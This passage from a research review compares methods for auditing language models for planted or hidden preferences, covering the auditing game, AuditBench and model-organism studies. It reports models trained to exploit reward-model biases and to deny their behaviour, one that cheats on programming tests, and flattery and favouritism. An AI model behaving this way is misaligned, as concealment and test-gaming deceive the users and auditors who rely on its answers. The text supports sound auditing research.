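The finance habit most resembles a commercial preference, since banks would profit from it. The climate habit would be the hardest to notice in a single answer, because nothing in the text looks out of place.

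On average, the finished model showed a trained habit in 37% of the answers where it could have, compared with 23% for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. The original's rate is well above zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate. The rate for the five held-back habits rose from 17% to 45%, although the later training never rewarded them. The model had evidently learned the general aim of doing whatever it had read that reward models score highly. To win, a team had to identify this aim and more than 90% of the habits.

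| Team | Access | Total working time | Route to the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | A feature that was active on a sentence about worrying AI behaviour |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 hours | Odd habits seen in chat, then related features |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 hours | Clues in the model's answers, then a search of the data |
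| 4 | Chat through an API | Over 70 hours | Did not find it |

All three successful teams settled the matter by finding some of the invented documents, about one in 10,000 of the texts they had received. Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read the texts associated with the features it activated. Team 2 found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and used it as a starting point. Team 3 began the model's replies with words that suggested private notes, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a recurring fictional name in the data led it to the documents.

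The training data probably mattered more than internal features, although the table seems to favor the latter. Team 3 succeeded using only the model's outputs and the data, even though it also had the weights. Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights, and identified fewer than 15% of the habits, or at most seven. Marks and colleagues later found that a small, separate language model could replace Team 1's key step. When they used it to rank the training texts by similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence, an invented document came 20th.

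Sparse autoencoders had one advantage over that search. Their features could connect a recipe with misplaced chocolate to a report about reward models. The search usually failed to do this because the two texts don't resemble each other. But four teams are too few to rank the methods by speed, and another tester with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 failed to solve a prototype in nine hours.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. Two output-based methods that had worked on the original model failed on this one. However, a public sparse autoencoder, whose makers had never seen the invented documents, had a feature that was active where the model recommended films, urged people to vote or quoted a country's population. In ordinary text, the feature was mostly active on chemistry and other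 technical subjects, so its label might not have caught an auditor's attention. The researchers knew which habits to look for and are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models and audited them with an investigator agent, because a single model can't show which method works best in general. They made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours. They planted the behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents, then gave the model weaker or stronger training that made it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

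Some of the behaviours are close to favouritism. One model promotes itself when presenting information, another leans toward Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third expresses scepticism about specific AI laws. Others are conversational habits, such as flattering the user. One model gives uncritical praise, but only to researchers from Anthropic.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote about 25,000 tokens during each audit and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, and ran each 16 times on every model, or 896 times in all. Some of the results were:

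| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting, used by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Beginning the model's reply, in batches | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

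The three unusual ways of prompting, which appear again below in batches, made no clear difference when used by hand, since one percentage point is only about nine audits out of 896. They became the best tools when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, so a large part of the gain must come from the number and variety of the prompts. This fits the earlier sampling calculation, in which new prompts helped much more than repeats.

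The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Raw-text continuation found it in about 85% of audits of the document-trained models. Since the two groups are the same size, the rate for conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. The rates probably differ because the document-trained models had learned from raw text describing their own behaviour and tended to reproduce it. A commercial model that favours brand A may never have been trained on a description of that preference, so the 31% is probably the better guide to how often the method would work on such a model.

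Five of the tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, an activation oracle and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the logit lens translates an activation at a middle layer directly into likely next words. On document-trained models with the weaker form of further training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the matching conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%, and on models with the stronger training it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

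Plain chat reliably uncovered self-promotion, flattery and attempts to bond with the user, because the models showed them in ordinary answers. It also revealed a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits. A commercial audit should catch a model that promotes its maker in most of its answers just as easily.

Preferences with narrow triggers were much harder to detect. The agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through plain chat, and none of the internal tools helped. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another when it had the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test. Similarly, if a model recommended brand A only to people with sore knees, the users it invented might mention sore knees.

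The scoring is generous to the agent because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. A company would not take seriously an auditor who reported ten suspicions, of which at most one was right.

Some failures may also occur because the behaviour was planted too weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for test models, requiring the behaviour in more than half of the answers to suitable prompts and a clear increase over the original model. Of 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, only seven passed. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more than the original model did, but some may also have shown it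 too weakly for a fair test.

### Evidence that the agent fails to use

A tool's output can contain evidence of a planted behaviour without helping the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each tool's output to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often made little difference in a full audit. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

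In two thirds of the audits where the agent could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did. Batches helped partly because the agent no longer had to decide whether to ask.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of these audits it used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. It found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but it found the concern for animals in only 37 instead of 60. Steering toward honesty was worse, because the steered models often produced false confessions.

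The agent also failed to understand useful evidence when it saw it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder's list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer can easily recognise a clue, but an agent that sees "running shoes" in a long list of features has no particular reason to choose it over "tax" or "cooking".

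A stronger agent might narrow this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared. Until one does, a brand audit needs a fixed procedure for turning each promising feature into a batch of questions, so that the follow-up doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

### Why feature analysis worked in other studies

AuditBench's result for sparse autoencoders seems to conflict with Team 1's success in 90 minutes and with the atlas study, in which the feature for an invented dessert brand ranked first. But the studies applied the method to very different material.

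AuditBench's tool listed the features that were active on 50 fixed, general prompts. A feature for a shoe brand is unlikely to be active when someone asks a model about its goals. In the atlas study, the researchers instead used transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert. The general prompts worked best when the planted subject was related to AI. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with plain chat and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, but it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two batch tools.

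The sparse autoencoders also differed. AuditBench used a public one trained on the original Llama, while the teams in the auditing game had trained theirs on the altered model, with data that included the invented documents. When Team 1 looked at examples for a feature to interpret it, they found documents that revealed the planted preference.

Access to the original model also helps, and Minder and colleagues' subtraction method depends on it. None of AuditBench's internal tools compared the altered model with the original, so the agent had to pick out the planted behaviour from everything else the model represented.

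The comparison also depends on whether the model explains its decisions accurately. *Pando* (2026) reports that when models did so, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When explanations were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, especially those that use gradients to estimate how much each part of the computation contributed to a decision. If a model truthfully says that it recommends brand A for its cushioning, examining its activations may add little.

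### How the training method decides the result

The remaining difference is how the researchers planted the preference, and it can outweigh all the others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of this choice in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, and the behaviours in this study were a preference for Italian dishes, a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions, and false beliefs about baking cakes.

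The researchers planted each behaviour, such as recommending lasagne, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that the versions showed the behaviour about equally often, so frequency alone could not explain why one version was easier to detect than another. Six methods added a new round of training to a finished model. The seventh altered part of the data from OLMo's own preference-optimisation stage and reran that stage. This is much closer to how a real preference might arise, since the specialist brands that models tend to pick also seem to gain their lead at that stage.

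The researchers then tried to identify each behaviour from activations on unrelated prompts. With an activation oracle, they succeeded 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the behaviour came from OLMo's altered training stage. They also made 96 more models, each trained on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. The average success rate for these was 16.3%, and it fell to 5.6% when the first model had acquired the behaviour through preference optimisation. The same preference for Italian food, at the same strength, could therefore be easy or nearly impossible for an auditor to detect, depending on how the model acquired it.

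Chance doesn't seem to explain these differences, because training the cake models twice more on reshuffled data hardly changed the results. The order of the methods changed with the behaviour and the base model, so there is no simple rule for predicting which method makes a preference easy to find. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made detection clearly harder in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and little different in four. Minder and colleagues had found that such mixing removed most of the trace.

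Comparing a model with its original generally worked better than examining it alone, and sparse autoencoders gave little valid signal. The models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. The spread between versions is the more important finding, because it means a success rate for one kind of planting is little help in predicting the rate for another.

All these tests used prompts unrelated to the behaviour. With such prompts, a language model that read only the outputs also failed to identify most of the behaviours. An auditor who thought to ask what to cook for dinner could detect a preference for Italian food by counting the Italian dishes in the answers, however the researchers had trained the model.

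Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that each showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, and the other repeated itself. The logit lens produced more words related to the behaviour for the model that answered normally, so damage doesn't always make a planted behaviour easier to detect.

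They also planted three biases in medical answers, linked to a patient's sex, age or race, and audited 163 of the resulting models. All three internal tools helped the agent detect the racial bias, a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. For the age bias, steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Output-based audits did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. So the subject of a preference, and whether the model writes about it, can affect an audit's success as much as the choice of tool.

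### Whether planted preferences resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these studies is that real preferences arise differently from planted ones. Minder and colleagues warned that narrow training can leave traces that broader training does not, so an auditor of a planted behaviour can look for a concept that is out of place.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users, and had an investigator agent pick out unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how the behaviour's frequency changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared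 in 1 of 30.

Another case is close to a topical preference. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It also plotted sine waves for other MATLAB requests, but never for R or JavaScript. Nobody had to suspect sine waves beforehand to find this pattern. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

The researchers used these measurements to score three internal tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and Anthropic's written explanations of activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than without them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit either, so a weak agent is unlikely to be the only reason the tools didn't help. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked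 the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the written explanations stated the connection only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues also revisited the cases where those written explanations had helped Anthropic's researchers, including Claude's unexpected switches into Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may have saved time, but the researchers could have reached the same idea without it.

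This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. It is less conclusive for brand preferences, because the test involved identifying which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, while an auditor of shoe recommendations may want to know whether a model favours brand A across many prompts. Some natural habits also resemble planted ones in that they introduce unrelated concepts, which internal tools are good at spotting. ChatGPT, for example, mentioned goblins in answers to questions that had nothing to do with them. The test also excluded steering, because changing the activations would have been close to running the experiment itself.

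The objection applies much less to output-based methods. The auditing game and AuditBench trained their models not to admit what they do, whereas a model with an ordinary preference for Nike will readily name Nike when asked about shoes. Models trained to hide their behavior are therefore probably too easy a test for internal tools and too hard a test for plain questions when the preference being sought shows up in everyday answers.

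OLMo could allow a fairer test, since Parikh has already measured how its choices shifted during preference optimisation. Researchers could give auditors the published checkpoints from before and after that stage, without telling them what changed, and see which methods detect the shift.

### What each approach can reveal

Searching the training data belongs in the comparison as well, since it settled the auditing game.

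| | Repeated questions and swaps | Investigator agent with chat access | Internal features | Search of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a preference | Yes, if the auditor thinks to test for it | Often, if it shows in ordinary answers | Suggestive until a test of the outputs confirms it | No, only that the model could have learned it |
| Rate | Yes, with a margin of error | Only after a separate count | No | No |
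| Cause | Swaps separate the name from the text | Edits show which parts of a prompt matter | Steering can identify a signal that affects the answer | Can suggest a source, which retraining can test |
| Unsuspected topics | Only by comparing all the words in two sets of answers | Yes, within the range of prompts it tries | Sometimes, especially after narrow training and with the original model for comparison | Sometimes, if the data describe the habit |
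| Rare triggers | Needs thousands of varied prompts | Better when the model helps to invent users | Only if some prompt activates the feature | Yes, if the data mention the trigger |
| Cost | About half a cent per answer | From about a dollar for one behaviour | Low with a ready-made dictionary, high for a new one | Low once the data are indexed |
| Access | Chat | Chat | Weights, and ideally those of an earlier version | The training data |
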